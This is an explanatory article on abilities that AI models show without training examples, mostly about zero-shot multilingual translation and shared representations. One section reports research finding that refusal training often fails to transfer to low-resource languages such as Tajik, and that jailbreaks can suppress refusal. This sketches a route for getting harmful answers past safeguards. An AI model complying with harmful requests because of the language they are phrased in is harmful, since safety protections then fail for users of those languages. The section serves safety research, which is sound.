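# Untrained Abilities from Shared Representations in AI Models: Causes, Prediction and Testing

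## What is an ability that nobody trained?

An untrained ability is an AI model's ability to do a task that its training data contained no examples of. The standard example comes from *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), which showed that a system trained on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish sentences could produce reasonable translations from Portuguese into Spanish. The usual explanation is that the model represents a sentence in much the same way whatever language it is written in, so a skill that works on this shared representation in one language can work in others too. By the same reasoning, a chat model that learned in English to decline requests for help with a crime may also decline them in Tajik, but understanding the requests in Tajik does not guarantee that it will.

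### Inside the network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the result on. In a language model, software first splits the text into words or pieces of words and converts each into a list of numbers. The numbers that the neurons produce for a given input are the network's internal activity, and the last layer converts them into output, such as a score for every possible next word. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

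A representation is the pattern of activity inside a network that stands for some content. It is shared if the same content produces much the same pattern across several languages, tasks or types of input. A feature is a component of that activity that responds to one recognisable kind of content. In an image model, early layers may detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Language models have features for more abstract content. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers raised the feature's activity, the model wrote more about the bridge.

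A model has far too many features for each to have its own neuron. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that one layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that later layers can easily read, as long as only a few features are active at once.

What makes this possible is geometry. Three neurons produce three numbers, which fix a point in ordinary space; several thousand neurons fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Similar inputs land close together. In the example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), different cats all score high on features such as furriness and pointed ears, and so end up in a "cat" region. A direction is a line through this space along which one property varies. The textbook illustration comes from word representations in early language models,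 where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen":

queen ≈ king + v, where v is the direction from male to female.

Researchers often find a direction by comparing averages. They run the model on a set of inputs that have some property and on a set that lack it, average the activity for each set, and subtract:

v = (average with the property) − (average without it)

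For a new input with activity h, the dot product h · v measures how far the input lies along that line. Researchers can also add v to the activity, or remove it, and check whether the output changes. This test matters because a property can be readable from the activity without affecting what the model does.

Models do not represent every feature as a direction, and some apparent directions fail on other tests. Lee and colleagues describe models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also describe GloVe, an early set of word representations, which solved 75% of one collection of analogies like the king-and-queen one but under 30% of a larger collection. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts of whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while readouts of whether it was "mine" or "yours"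 reached 99%. A claim that a model "has a direction for X" therefore applies only to the model, layer, definition of X and inputs tested, and extending it to others requires new evidence.

### How a model gets its habits

Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model is mostly trained to predict the next piece of text, which gives it broad knowledge and most of its languages. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as radiological images or well-written answers to questions.

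Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline requests it should treat as harmful. Developers either train the model on such requests paired with refusals, or let it answer them and then reward refusals and penalise other answers. Pretraining text comes in whatever languages people have written on the web, but whoever writes or generates the refusal examples chooses their languages.

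### The grid of pairings

A pairing is one combination of conditions, such as a source and a target language, or a language and a type of request. The number of pairings grows much faster than the number of things paired. With n languages there are n(n − 1) directions of translation, since each language can be translated into every other. Training only on translation to and from English covers 2(n − 1) of them, a share of 2/n, which shrinks as languages are added.

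| Languages | Directions | To or from English | Unseen | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 198 | 9,702 | 2% |
| 1,600 | 2,558,400 | 3,198 | 2,555,202 | 0.1% |

The bottom row is close to current practice. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of translation models from Meta that translates from about 1,600 languages into about 1,200, or some 1.9 million directions.

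An unseen pairing is a combination that was missing from training although each of its parts was present. For example, the training data might include plenty of Icelandic and plenty of Chinese but no Icelandic–Chinese translations. A model that can still translate between the two does so zero-shot, meaning without any training examples of that pairing. Transfer is a broader term for any change, for better or worse, that training in one condition causes in another.

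*Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation for Southern African Languages* (Nyoni and Bassett, 2021) reports a small experiment in which training on related languages improved a trained ability and also produced an untrained one. A model trained only on about 21,000 English–isiZulu sentence pairs scored 8.7 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations. A model that already translated English into isiXhosa, a close relative of isiZulu, scored 14.8 after fine-tuning on the same pairs. Starting from the more distant Shona gave 9.6, but the isiXhosa dataset was also larger, so the closeness of the languages may not explain the whole gap. Nyoni and Bassett then trained a model on English to isiXhosa and isiXhosa to isiZulu, without any English–isiZulu pairs. It scored 10.6 on English to isiZulu, higher than the model trained only on that pair. This was a favourable case because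 isiXhosa and isiZulu share much of their vocabulary.

Zero-shot translation looks weaker across a larger set of languages. Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, collected training sentences for 2,200 of the 9,900 directions among 100 languages. They trained one copy of a model only on pairings with English and another on the wider set. In translation between languages other than English, the first copy averaged 5.7 BLEU and the second 15.9. Part of that gain is expected, because the second copy had seen many of the test pairings. But the wider training also raised the score on pairings that neither copy had seen, from 7.6 to 18.5.

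The grid can include more than languages. Suppose a developer recognises 20 kinds of harmful request and offers a model in 100 languages that accepts text, speech, images and video. That makes 8,000 combinations of request, language and input type, and refusal training in typed English covers 20 of them.

### Untrained and unplanned

An ability is untrained if the data held no example of it, and unplanned if the developer did not aim for it or did not test for it. People often call an ability "untrained" when they mean only that it surprised the developer.

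Developers can plan for an ability without training a model on examples of it. In May 2022 Google added 24 languages to Google Translate, among them Quechua, Mizo and Lingala, using a model that learned to translate them "without ever seeing an example". Caswell and Bapna (2022) describe the method in *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate*. The model trained on plain text in 1,138 languages and on translations for only 112 of them. With the plain text, it practised restoring sentences from which software had deleted random stretches. A marker at the start of each input named the output language, and the engineers used the same markers for restoring and translating. The model therefore learned to respond to a marker with a fluent sentence in that language, close in meaning to the input, whether the input was damaged text or a foreign sentence.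 Native speakers helped to judge the results. The team later had the model generate translations, filtered them and trained it on them, so the released version had seen examples, though only artificial ones.

In the reverse case, nobody aimed for a skill, but the training data may well have taught it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" its model Claude Mythos Preview for computer security, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. On publicly known flaws, a model may simply have remembered the answer. Anthropic did test for the skill, so it was unplanned only as a goal of training. There is also no reason to think the skill was untrained, since training data with large amounts of code very likely includes discussions of faulty code.

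Much of the safety risk comes from developers not planning for an ability. Google's translation researchers knew which languages to check, but an ability that nobody expects may reach users before anyone has examined it, whether or not the training data contained examples of it.

### Where surprising abilities come from

A surprising ability can have at least three origins. The model may use a shared representation to recombine parts that it learned separately. The training data may contain rare examples that nobody noticed, in which case the ability was trained after all. Or the ability may be absent in small models and appear in larger ones.

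Researchers call this last kind of skill emergent. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, take the most common definition from Jason Wei and colleagues, who listed 137 such abilities. Under this definition, performance stays near chance up to some model size, then rises well above it, and the rise cannot be predicted from the trend among smaller models. Critics reply that the jump can come from the scoring. If a ten-step problem counts as solved only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in a thousand, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about one in three. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the number of problems solved. Berti and colleagues conclude that smoother scoring removes some of the jumps but not all. For some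 tasks, otherwise identical models with different random starting points split into a group that has the skill and a group that lacks it.

Emergence in this sense involves comparing small models with large ones, regardless of what the training data contained. Recombination, the subject here, involves comparing pairings within one model. The two can occur together, since a model may need a certain size before its representations are shared enough to recombine. To establish recombination, researchers have to rule out examples hidden in the training data, which is hard when that data is a large part of the web.

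### Understanding a request and refusing it

An ability is something a model can do, and a behaviour is what it does when asked. For example, understanding a harmful request in Tajik is an ability, while refusing it is a behaviour. If neither transfers from English, the model is of little use in Tajik, including for causing harm. If both transfer, the model works the same way in both languages. The danger arises when understanding transfers but refusal does not, because the model may then comply with harmful requests in Tajik that it would refuse in English.

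Refusal behaviour, at least, can fail almost entirely to carry over from one language to another. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, gave harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available chat model. The model did not refuse 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik, a low-resource language (one with little text available for training). These figures do not show that the model understood the Tajik requests or that its answers were useful.

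In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion weights correctly identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Poor understanding can also make a model look safe. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the models' harmless answers in English but only 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages, where more of the harmless answers were failures. In a test that counts only harmful answers, those failures would be mistaken for the effect of safety training.

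Still, poor understanding cannot fully explain why models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a direction computed from the high-resource languages alone still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones, so some information about harmfulness had transferred even though refusal often had not. This is modest evidence of understanding, because a model could detect that a request is about weapons without following the details.

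Studies of models' internal representations support the same conclusion. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the direction for harmfulness and the direction for refusal, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, cites experiments in which jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around refusal training) suppressed the refusal while the internal signal of harm remained.

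A model can also have one ability in a language but lack another. Alastruey and colleagues found that many models can understand languages that they cannot write accurately. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in a language even if it cannot write a usable answer in that language, and the user can ask for the answer in English.

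## How did a translation system handle language pairs it had never seen?

By 2016 Google Translate supported more than 100 languages, and using a separate model for each direction of translation would have required about 10,000 models. Johnson and colleagues wanted to replace many of these with a single model. Its ability to translate between language pairs it had not been trained on was a side benefit, which they had initially expected not to work at all.

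### One network and one marker

Google's existing translation network had an encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation one piece at a time. Before the decoder writes each piece, a component called attention computes a weighted average of the encoder's lists, giving the most weight to the parts of the source that matter most for that piece. This average, called the context vector, is the main way information passes from the encoder to the decoder.

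Several earlier multilingual systems had a separate encoder or decoder for each language. Johnson and colleagues used one encoder, one decoder and one vocabulary for all of them. The vocabulary usually had 32,000 entries, which were common words and fragments of rarer ones. They changed only the data, adding an artificial marker at the start of every source sentence to indicate the target language. They did not mark the source language, so the model had to infer it from the text.

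With this design, the only new thing in a zero-shot request is the combination of inputs. Portuguese sentences and the Spanish marker both appeared in training, but never together.

### How BLEU works

BLEU scores a translation by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation, called the reference:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. B penalizes short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

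Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the cat lay on the mat". Five of the six words match, as do three of the five two-word sequences and one of the four three-word sequences, but none of the four-word sequences. On its own, this output would score zero, so the software normally adds up the matches over a whole test set before computing the shares.

BLEU gives a good translation a lower score if it uses different words from the reference translation. Scores also vary with the target language and the test set, so they are best compared within one test. A perfect translation into the wrong language scores close to zero.

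### Portuguese to Spanish, and Spanish to Japanese

The usual way to translate between two languages without shared training data is bridging, also called pivoting. One model translates the sentence into English, and the same model or another then translates the English into the target language. Bridging takes about twice as long as direct translation, and errors in the first step carry over into the second. Johnson and colleagues compared bridging with zero-shot translation from Portuguese into Spanish.

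| System | Portuguese–Spanish training data | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish | None | 21.62 |
| One model, trained on both of these and their reverses | None | 24.75 |
| Bridging through English | None | 30.91 |
| A model for Portuguese→Spanish only | All available | 31.50 |
| The four-direction model after further training | A small amount | 31.77 |

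Zero-shot translation worked, but it was at least six points worse than bridging.

The rise from 21.62 to 24.75 surprised Johnson and colleagues. The added directions, English to Portuguese and Spanish to English, trained the model to write Portuguese and read Spanish, but the test required it to read Portuguese and write Spanish. The model also had to fit twice as many directions into the same number of weights. The researchers concluded that it must have learned a form of interlingua, a common internal representation for all three languages, so that training in one direction could help in another.

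At least part of the gain may have a simpler cause. In the model with two directions, the marker was redundant, because Portuguese input always led to English output and English input always led to Spanish. In the model with four directions, English input could lead to either Spanish or Portuguese, and only the marker showed which. The second model therefore had to learn to use the marker, which zero-shot requests also require.

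A little direct data closed the gap with bridging. The further training in the last row used about a tenth as many Portuguese–Spanish sentences as the dedicated model. In another experiment, a model trained only on translation between English and each of Belarusian, Russian and Ukrainian scored 16.73 when translating Ukrainian into Russian. Further training with direct examples, lasting 3% as long as the original training, raised the score to 29.92, close to the 30.53 of a model that had the direct examples from the start. These quick gains suggest that the zero-shot models already had most of the necessary skill.

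Zero-shot translation did worse between less closely related languages. From Spanish into Japanese, it scored 9.14, while bridging scored 18.00. This test used a larger-scale model with 12 training directions, so the distance between the languages may not be the only reason for the drop.

### Evidence for a common internal form

To test the idea of an interlingua, Johnson and colleagues examined the network's internal activity. They used a model trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, and collected 74 triples of sentences with the same meaning in the three languages. The model translated each sentence into the other two languages, producing 444 translations. A third of these were between Japanese and Korean, a pair the model had not been trained on.

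The researchers recorded the context vector at every step, 9,978 in all, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two or three while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible. The vectors grouped by meaning. One cluster contained the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere from English, Japanese and Korean. A shared representation should produce this kind of grouping across languages, though t-SNE plots can make groups look cleaner than they are.

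When Johnson and colleagues plotted translations of 153 triples from the Portuguese–Spanish model with two training directions, however, many of the zero-shot translations lay in a large region separate from the trained directions. Translations in that region tended to have lower BLEU scores.

To measure this, they treated the vectors for each translation as points along a path. They then compared the path of a zero-shot translation, γ₁, with the path of the same translation from a trained pair, γ₂:

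distance = (1/m) × Σ d(γ₁(tᵢ), γ₂(tᵢ)), where tᵢ = i/(m − 1) and i runs from 0 to m − 1

Here m is the number of word pieces in the longer sentence and d is the distance between two points. The correlation between this distance and BLEU was −0.42, so translations further from the trained path tended to be worse. The relationship is moderate, since squaring the correlation shows that distance accounts for about 18% of the variation in BLEU.

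A shared component does not guarantee a shared representation. Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018), in *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, gave each language its own encoder and decoder and passed every translation through one shared layer between them. When they trained the system only on translation to and from English, zero-shot translation between French and Russian scored below 1 BLEU.

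Lu and colleagues argued that the model had learned two separate tasks. The shared layer's output for French always went to the English decoder, while its output for English always went to some other decoder. No decoder received both, so training did not push French and English sentences with the same meaning towards the same representation. They then added a copying task, in which the model had to reproduce sentences in their own language. The English decoder now received English as well as French, and the French-to-Russian score rose to 18.24. Published results for the same direction were 8.77 for Google's design, 20.87 for bridging and 28.29 for direct training.

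### Answers in the wrong language

When other researchers applied Google's design to public data, they often found a wider gap between zero-shot translation and bridging, and much of the gap came from output in the wrong language. In *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained a model to translate between English and German and between English and French. From German into French, it scored 17.00, against 26.25 with bridging. Only 60% of its output was in French, while 25% was in German, mostly copies of the source sentence, and 14% was in English. From French into German, 54% of the output was in the right language.

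During training, the model had translated German and French sentences only into English. According to Arivazhagan and colleagues, it therefore never properly learned that the marker decides the output language, and changing the marker at test time often had little effect. On the sentences that the model did translate into the right language, it scored only 0.5 BLEU below bridging in one direction and 2.7 below in the other. This comparison somewhat favors the zero-shot model because it excludes the sentences that the model failed to translate into the right language.

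Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, put a number on the problem. They measured the mutual information between the source language i and the language z of the output, which in its standard form is:

I(i; z) = Σ p(i, z) × log [p(i, z) / (p(i) × p(z))]

The mutual information between the source language and the output language is zero if knowing the first doesn't help you predict the second. It should be near zero when a model has to translate every language into every other, and it is high if Spanish input almost always produces English. Gu and colleagues found that zero-shot quality fell as mutual information rose.

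They also found that more training could make the problem worse. In one example, a model translating from Russian into Chinese wrote Chinese early in training, then began to mix in English words and finally wrote only English. Its scores on the trained directions could still improve during this time, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the problem. Settings that made training easier, such as processing more examples at a time, tended to strengthen the false link between source and output language.

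With 100 languages, the failure was severe. Zhang, Williams and colleagues released OPUS-100 in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (2020). It contains 55 million sentence pairs, all with English on one side, so a model trained on it sees no examples of the 9,702 directions between the other languages. On a sample of these directions, a standard model scored 3.97 BLEU and wrote only 36% of its translations in the right language. Some translations mixed languages. When asked to translate a French sentence into German, the model wrote "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal." A network four times as deep, with extra components for each target language, still scored only 5.24, so a lack of capacity was not the main cause.

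### Remedies

Arivazhagan and colleagues changed what the training process rewards. To the usual translation error they added a penalty for representing an English sentence and its translation differently:

total error = translation error + λ × distance between the two encodings

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, which moves the encodings of German and French sentences towards those of their English counterparts so that the decoder can treat them alike. The method needs no German–French sentences, real or artificial, and scores on the trained directions stayed about the same. A cruder approach, switching off more of the network at random during training, also improved zero-shot translation but lowered the English-to-French score by about three points.

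Gu and colleagues tried two other methods. In the first, they trained the decoder alone before any translation training, with zeros in place of the source sentence, so that it learned to connect each marker with a language before it could learn the false link. In the second, called back-translation, they used a model to generate artificial sentence pairs for every missing direction and trained on those too.

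Zhang and colleagues made back-translation practical for thousands of directions. During a further round of training, they had the model translate each example's target sentence into a randomly chosen language, then trained it to translate the result back. For example, an English–German pair could produce an artificial Hindi–German pair. The method lowered scores on the trained directions by about half a BLEU point.

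| Remedy | Unseen directions tested | BLEU before | BLEU after | Bridging with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for different encodings | German→French | 17.00 | 25.85 | 26.25 |
| Training the decoder first | Among Arabic, Russian and Chinese | 15.0 | 30.6 | 33.8 |
| Artificial pairs for all directions | Among Arabic, Russian and Chinese | 15.0 | 37.1 | 33.8 |
| Random back-translation | Among six languages | 5.24 | 14.08 | 14.71 |

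The two methods that use artificial pairs are no longer strictly zero-shot. The other two show that a model can nearly match bridging without any such examples.

A translation must be in the right language, but that may not be enough to make it good. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the share of output in the right language and BLEU, which suggests that the wrong language explained most of the failure. But *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports a method that changed only how the software chose among possible translations, not the model itself. On OPUS-100 it cut wrong-language output from 65.79% to 25.34%, yet BLEU rose by only 0.9 points on average, so many of the translations now in the right language must still have been poor.

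Whether direct translation beats bridging depends partly on the languages. In *Improving Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation on Language-specific Encoders-Decoders*, Liao, Shi and colleagues (2021) built a model in which the languages shared only the upper layers of their encoders, and trained it to restore damaged sentences. Its zero-shot translations between French and Spanish scored 38.2 in both directions, more than three points above bridging. Among Arabic, Russian and Chinese, it averaged 31.96, about two points below bridging. One likely reason is that English lacks distinctions that French and Spanish share, such as formal and informal "you", so translating through English can lose them.

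Bridging also works less well when it needs several steps. Gu and colleagues tested German-to-Dutch translation with training data that connected the two languages only through English, Italian and Romanian. Translating through the whole chain scored 18.3, while the zero-shot model scored 24.0 without any remedy.

### Language models since 2025

Most current translation research uses general language models, and it is much harder to tell which language pairs these models have never seen. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes their basic translation ability to training text that happens to contain a sentence next to its translation. But researchers can control the fine-tuning data, and several have tested whether fine-tuning on some translation directions helps with others.

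Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *EnAnchored-X2X*, fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion weights on 150,000 sentence pairs between English and nine other languages, and tested them on the 72 translation directions among those nine. One of the two main measures was BLEURT, which uses a trained neural network to score translations against a reference. Llama 2's score rose from 68.56 to 72.05 for translation out of English but fell from 63.42 to 61.92 for translation among the other languages. TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 with much more multilingual pretraining, gained over five points among the other languages after the same fine-tuning. English-centred training can therefore improve translation between other languages, but it did not do so reliably.

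Bridging through English still beat direct translation for all three fine-tuned models, by 6.6 points for Llama 2 and only 0.5 for the newer Qwen2.5. Yang and colleagues then had the models generate artificial translations for all 72 directions, using both the source sentence and its English version. After the models were trained on the best of these, direct translation slightly outperformed bridging. The lead was larger on a German–French news test than on the main test, FLORES-200, which favours systems that go through English because its non-English sentences are themselves translations from English.

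Wrong-language output also persists. In *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, Stap and Monz (2025) tested TowerBase on 132 directions among 12 languages. The standard Tower fine-tuning data covers six of these languages. Before fine-tuning, the model answered in the wrong language 44% of the time when one of the two languages was outside the covered six, and 65% when both were. Fine-tuning on the 30 directions among the covered six reduced these rates to 13% and 31%, although it included no examples of the other languages. Fine-tuning on all 132 directions eliminated wrong-language output.

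Training on the 30 directions also worked better than training on a smaller set of 10 that were all to or from English. This fits the 2019 explanation that when each source language is paired with several target languages in training, the model has to follow the instruction about which one to write. Stap and Monz found that wider training also made the model's middle layers represent related target languages more similarly, and slightly improved even the directions the narrower training had focused on. With 272 directions, though, translation for the well-covered pairs got slightly worse.

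Some evidence suggests that models are often weakest at the last step, writing the answer in the requested language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The correct meaning appeared in the middle layers about equally often in both, but the larger model was better at expressing it in the target language. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) found that translation quality depended little on how similarly a model represents the source and target languages, except when the languages were closely related. This would make sense if models translate through English internally unless the two languages are close enough to translate directly. However, the result for related languages rests on only 14 translation directions.

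Translation quality still varies widely between language pairs in newer models. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) reports COMET scores for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. COMET is another learned score, and higher is better. The model averaged 0.77 on ten directions without English, 0.87 on six from English and 0.84 on six into English. These averages cover different languages, so they do not isolate the effect of leaving English out. Korean to Chinese scored 0.89, higher than any direction with English, while Korean to French scored 0.67.

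Automatic scores can also miss translations into the wrong language. As *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) points out, COMET may give a high score to a Russian translation when the request was for Ukrainian. Stap and Monz dealt with this by giving every wrong-language answer a score of zero. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, says that older learned scores no longer agree well with human judgement, and uses a strong language model to judge translations instead.

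The best systems now take more steps to produce each translation. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write and refine several candidate translations, then vote on them in pairs. Their system covered all 23 directions in the 2026 edition of WMT, the field's main annual competition. WMT24++, another widely used test, has 55 directions, all out of English. These are less than 2% of the 3,080 directions that its languages and dialects could form.

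## Why can shared representations cover unseen pairings?

A model that translates through a shared representation must be able to read each language into the representation and write each language out of it. For 100 languages that makes 200 skills, and training only to and from English exercises all of them. If every language leads to the same representation, the model needs no new skills to translate between two languages other than English. But the standard OPUS-100 model was trained this way and mostly failed at those translations, so the argument must depend on conditions that training does not always create.

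*On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* (Zhao, Hu and Risteski, 2020) proves two theorems about these conditions. One gives a minimum error for a model that represents two languages too similarly. The other gives a maximum error for language pairs the model has never seen, if all languages express a common set of meanings.

### The cost of making languages look the same

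Suppose a model translates French and German into English, and its decoder uses only the encoder's output. For simplicity, assume that each sentence has one correct translation, and let the error be the share of sentences the model gets wrong.

The theorem compares two collections of text by their total variation distance:

d(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

Here P(s) and Q(s) are the shares of sentence s in the two collections. The distance is 0 if the collections have the same mix of sentences and 1 if they have no sentence in common. Suppose the English side of the French–English data is half news and half sport, while the English side of the German–English data is 80% news and 20% sport. If the mix of sentences within news is the same in both collections, and likewise within sport, the distance is 0.3.

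Now suppose that training makes French and German almost indistinguishable inside the model, in the sense that the overall distributions of their internal activity differ by at most ε. Then:

error(French→English) + error(German→English) ≥ d − ε

The proof has three steps. First, a decoder cannot separate what the encoder has merged, so the collection of English sentences that the model writes from French and the collection it writes from German also differ by at most ε. Second, a translator that is wrong on 10% of sentences changes only those sentences, so its collection is at most 0.1 away from the correct one. Third, the direct distance d between the correct English for the French data and the correct English for the German data is no longer than the route through the model's two outputs, which is at most the French error plus ε plus the German error.

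With d = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, the two errors sum to at least 0.25, so at least one is 0.125 or more, and the model gets at least one sentence in eight wrong in that language, however much data and computing power it has. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to many source and target languages, with a marker for the target language as in Google's system. The error in the worst direction is then at least half the largest such distance, minus ε/2.

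This theorem concerns whole distributions, and a model can represent translations of the same sentence identically without making the distributions match. If the French data has more sport than the German data, an encoder that preserves meaning will produce more sport-like activity for French. In the example, ε would then be at least 0.3, and the theorem would allow an error of zero. Errors arise when training pushes the two distributions together regardless of meaning, because some sentences about sport must then be given representations that belong to news. Arivazhagan and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because it compares each sentence with its own translation.

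A developer can also avoid the limit by giving the decoder the source sentence as well as the shared representation. The decoder can then distinguish sentences that the encoder has given the same representation, so the first step of the proof no longer holds.

### How trained pairs connect the rest

For their positive result, Zhao and colleagues assume that languages share a space of meanings, so a sentence and its translation come from the same meaning. Each language has an encoder that turns a sentence, written as a list of numbers, into its meaning, and running the encoder backwards turns the meaning into a sentence. English text then has the same distribution whichever language it is paired with, so d = 0 and the minimum error disappears.

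The model learns one encoder per language. To translate from language L to language L′, it applies the encoder for L and then runs the encoder for L′ backwards. Picture the languages as points, with a link between any two that have training data in common. If the links connect all the languages, and each link has enough data, then with high probability:

error(L, L′) ≤ 2ρ² × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ)

The terms e₁ to eₘ are the error bounds for the links on a path from L to L′. The number ρ limits how much an encoder can stretch the distance between two points. Error here is the distance from the output to the correct translation in the space of sentences, no longer the share of wrong answers.

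The proof starts with the perfect translation from L to L′ and swaps in the learned encoders one link at a time. Each swap introduces at most that link's error, which the learned encoders may then amplify, and this amplification accounts for the ρ². The factor of 2 arises because a link's error is at most e on training sentences but can be up to 2e on new ones.

Ten languages form 45 pairs, but nine links are enough to connect them, either by joining nine languages to one hub or by placing all ten in a chain. In this example, ρ = 1 and each link has an error bound of 0.01.

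| Arrangement | Links between the farthest pair | Error bound for that pair | Average bound over the 36 unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 2 | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chain | 9 | 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.087 |

Bringing the chain's worst bound down to 0.04 would require an error bound of about 0.002 for each link. The number of sentences the theorem requires grows slightly faster than 1/e² as the error bound e shrinks, so each link would need more than 20 times as much data.

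These figures are upper bounds on the error for an unseen pair, given the assumptions. The real error may be much lower, because a link can do better than its bound and errors from different links can partly cancel. The bound is lower for hubs than for chains, but a chain could still outperform a hub, so the theorem cannot be used to predict which of two unseen pairs will turn out better.

The bounds also depend on how error is defined. Zhao and colleagues define it as a squared distance, but their proof adds plain distances. The bounds of 0.04 for the hub and 0.18 for the chain are correct if error means plain distance throughout. If it means squared distance, correcting the proof raises them to 0.08 and 1.62. The corrected bound grows with the square of the number of links, so it increases more for long paths.

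The theorem assumes that every encoder is invertible on an infinite space and that its output never goes beyond some fixed distance M. No encoder can meet both requirements, because an invertible map of the whole space onto itself must reach every point, including those beyond M. The paper's own example of a suitable family, the invertible matrices, fails because doubling the input to a matrix doubles the output. The assumption makes sense only if sentences and meanings stay within a bounded region, which is a reasonable restriction for a real network, but the theorem does not include it.

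Setting ρ = 1 is also generous, because it means that neither an encoder nor its inverse can stretch any distance. Every language would then have to be a rotated, mirrored or shifted copy of every other. With ρ = 2, the bounds quadruple, to 0.16 for the hub and 0.72 for the chain.

The theorem also assumes that the decoder is the encoder run backwards, so a model that can encode a language into the common space can also decode that language from it. Most translation systems have to learn the decoding step. The copying task that Lu and colleagues added teaches it by training each decoder to undo its own encoder.

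### Colours and shapes

Similar reasoning applies to pairings of other kinds. Take pictures of ten shapes in ten colours, and suppose that a model's internal activity for each picture is the sum of one part for the colour and another for the shape:

f(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

Three combinations then determine a fourth:

f(red, circle) = f(red, square) + f(blue, circle) − f(blue, square)

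*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proved that two combinations per value can be enough for a model with this additive structure to generalise to the rest. In the ten-by-ten case, a simple classifier trained on 20 combinations would correctly name the colour and shape in the other 80.

Several conditions must hold. The activity must be exactly additive. The parts for the 10 colours and 10 shapes must together span 19 dimensions, so that the classifier can tell them all apart. The training data must contain equally many pictures of each seen combination, and other properties, such as position, must vary evenly. In the proof, the seen combinations also form a ring: colour 1 appears with shapes 1 and 2, colour 2 with shapes 2 and 3, and so on, until colour 10 appears with shapes 10 and 1.

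The ring connects all the colours and shapes, just as the links connect the languages. If colours 1 to 5 appeared only with shapes 1 to 5, and colours 6 to 10 only with shapes 6 to 10, each value could still appear in two combinations. But no combination would connect the two groups, so the activity for colour 1 with shape 6 would remain unknown. The ring has 20 combinations, one more than the minimum needed to connect 20 values.

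Getting a model to be additive is the hard part. Uselis and colleagues trained image networks from scratch on six of the nine combinations of three values of one attribute with three values of another. The networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy at recognising digits was about 78 percentage points lower on unseen pairings of digit and colour. In a similar test with only three training combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 points when the networks trained on four times as many pictures of the same combinations.

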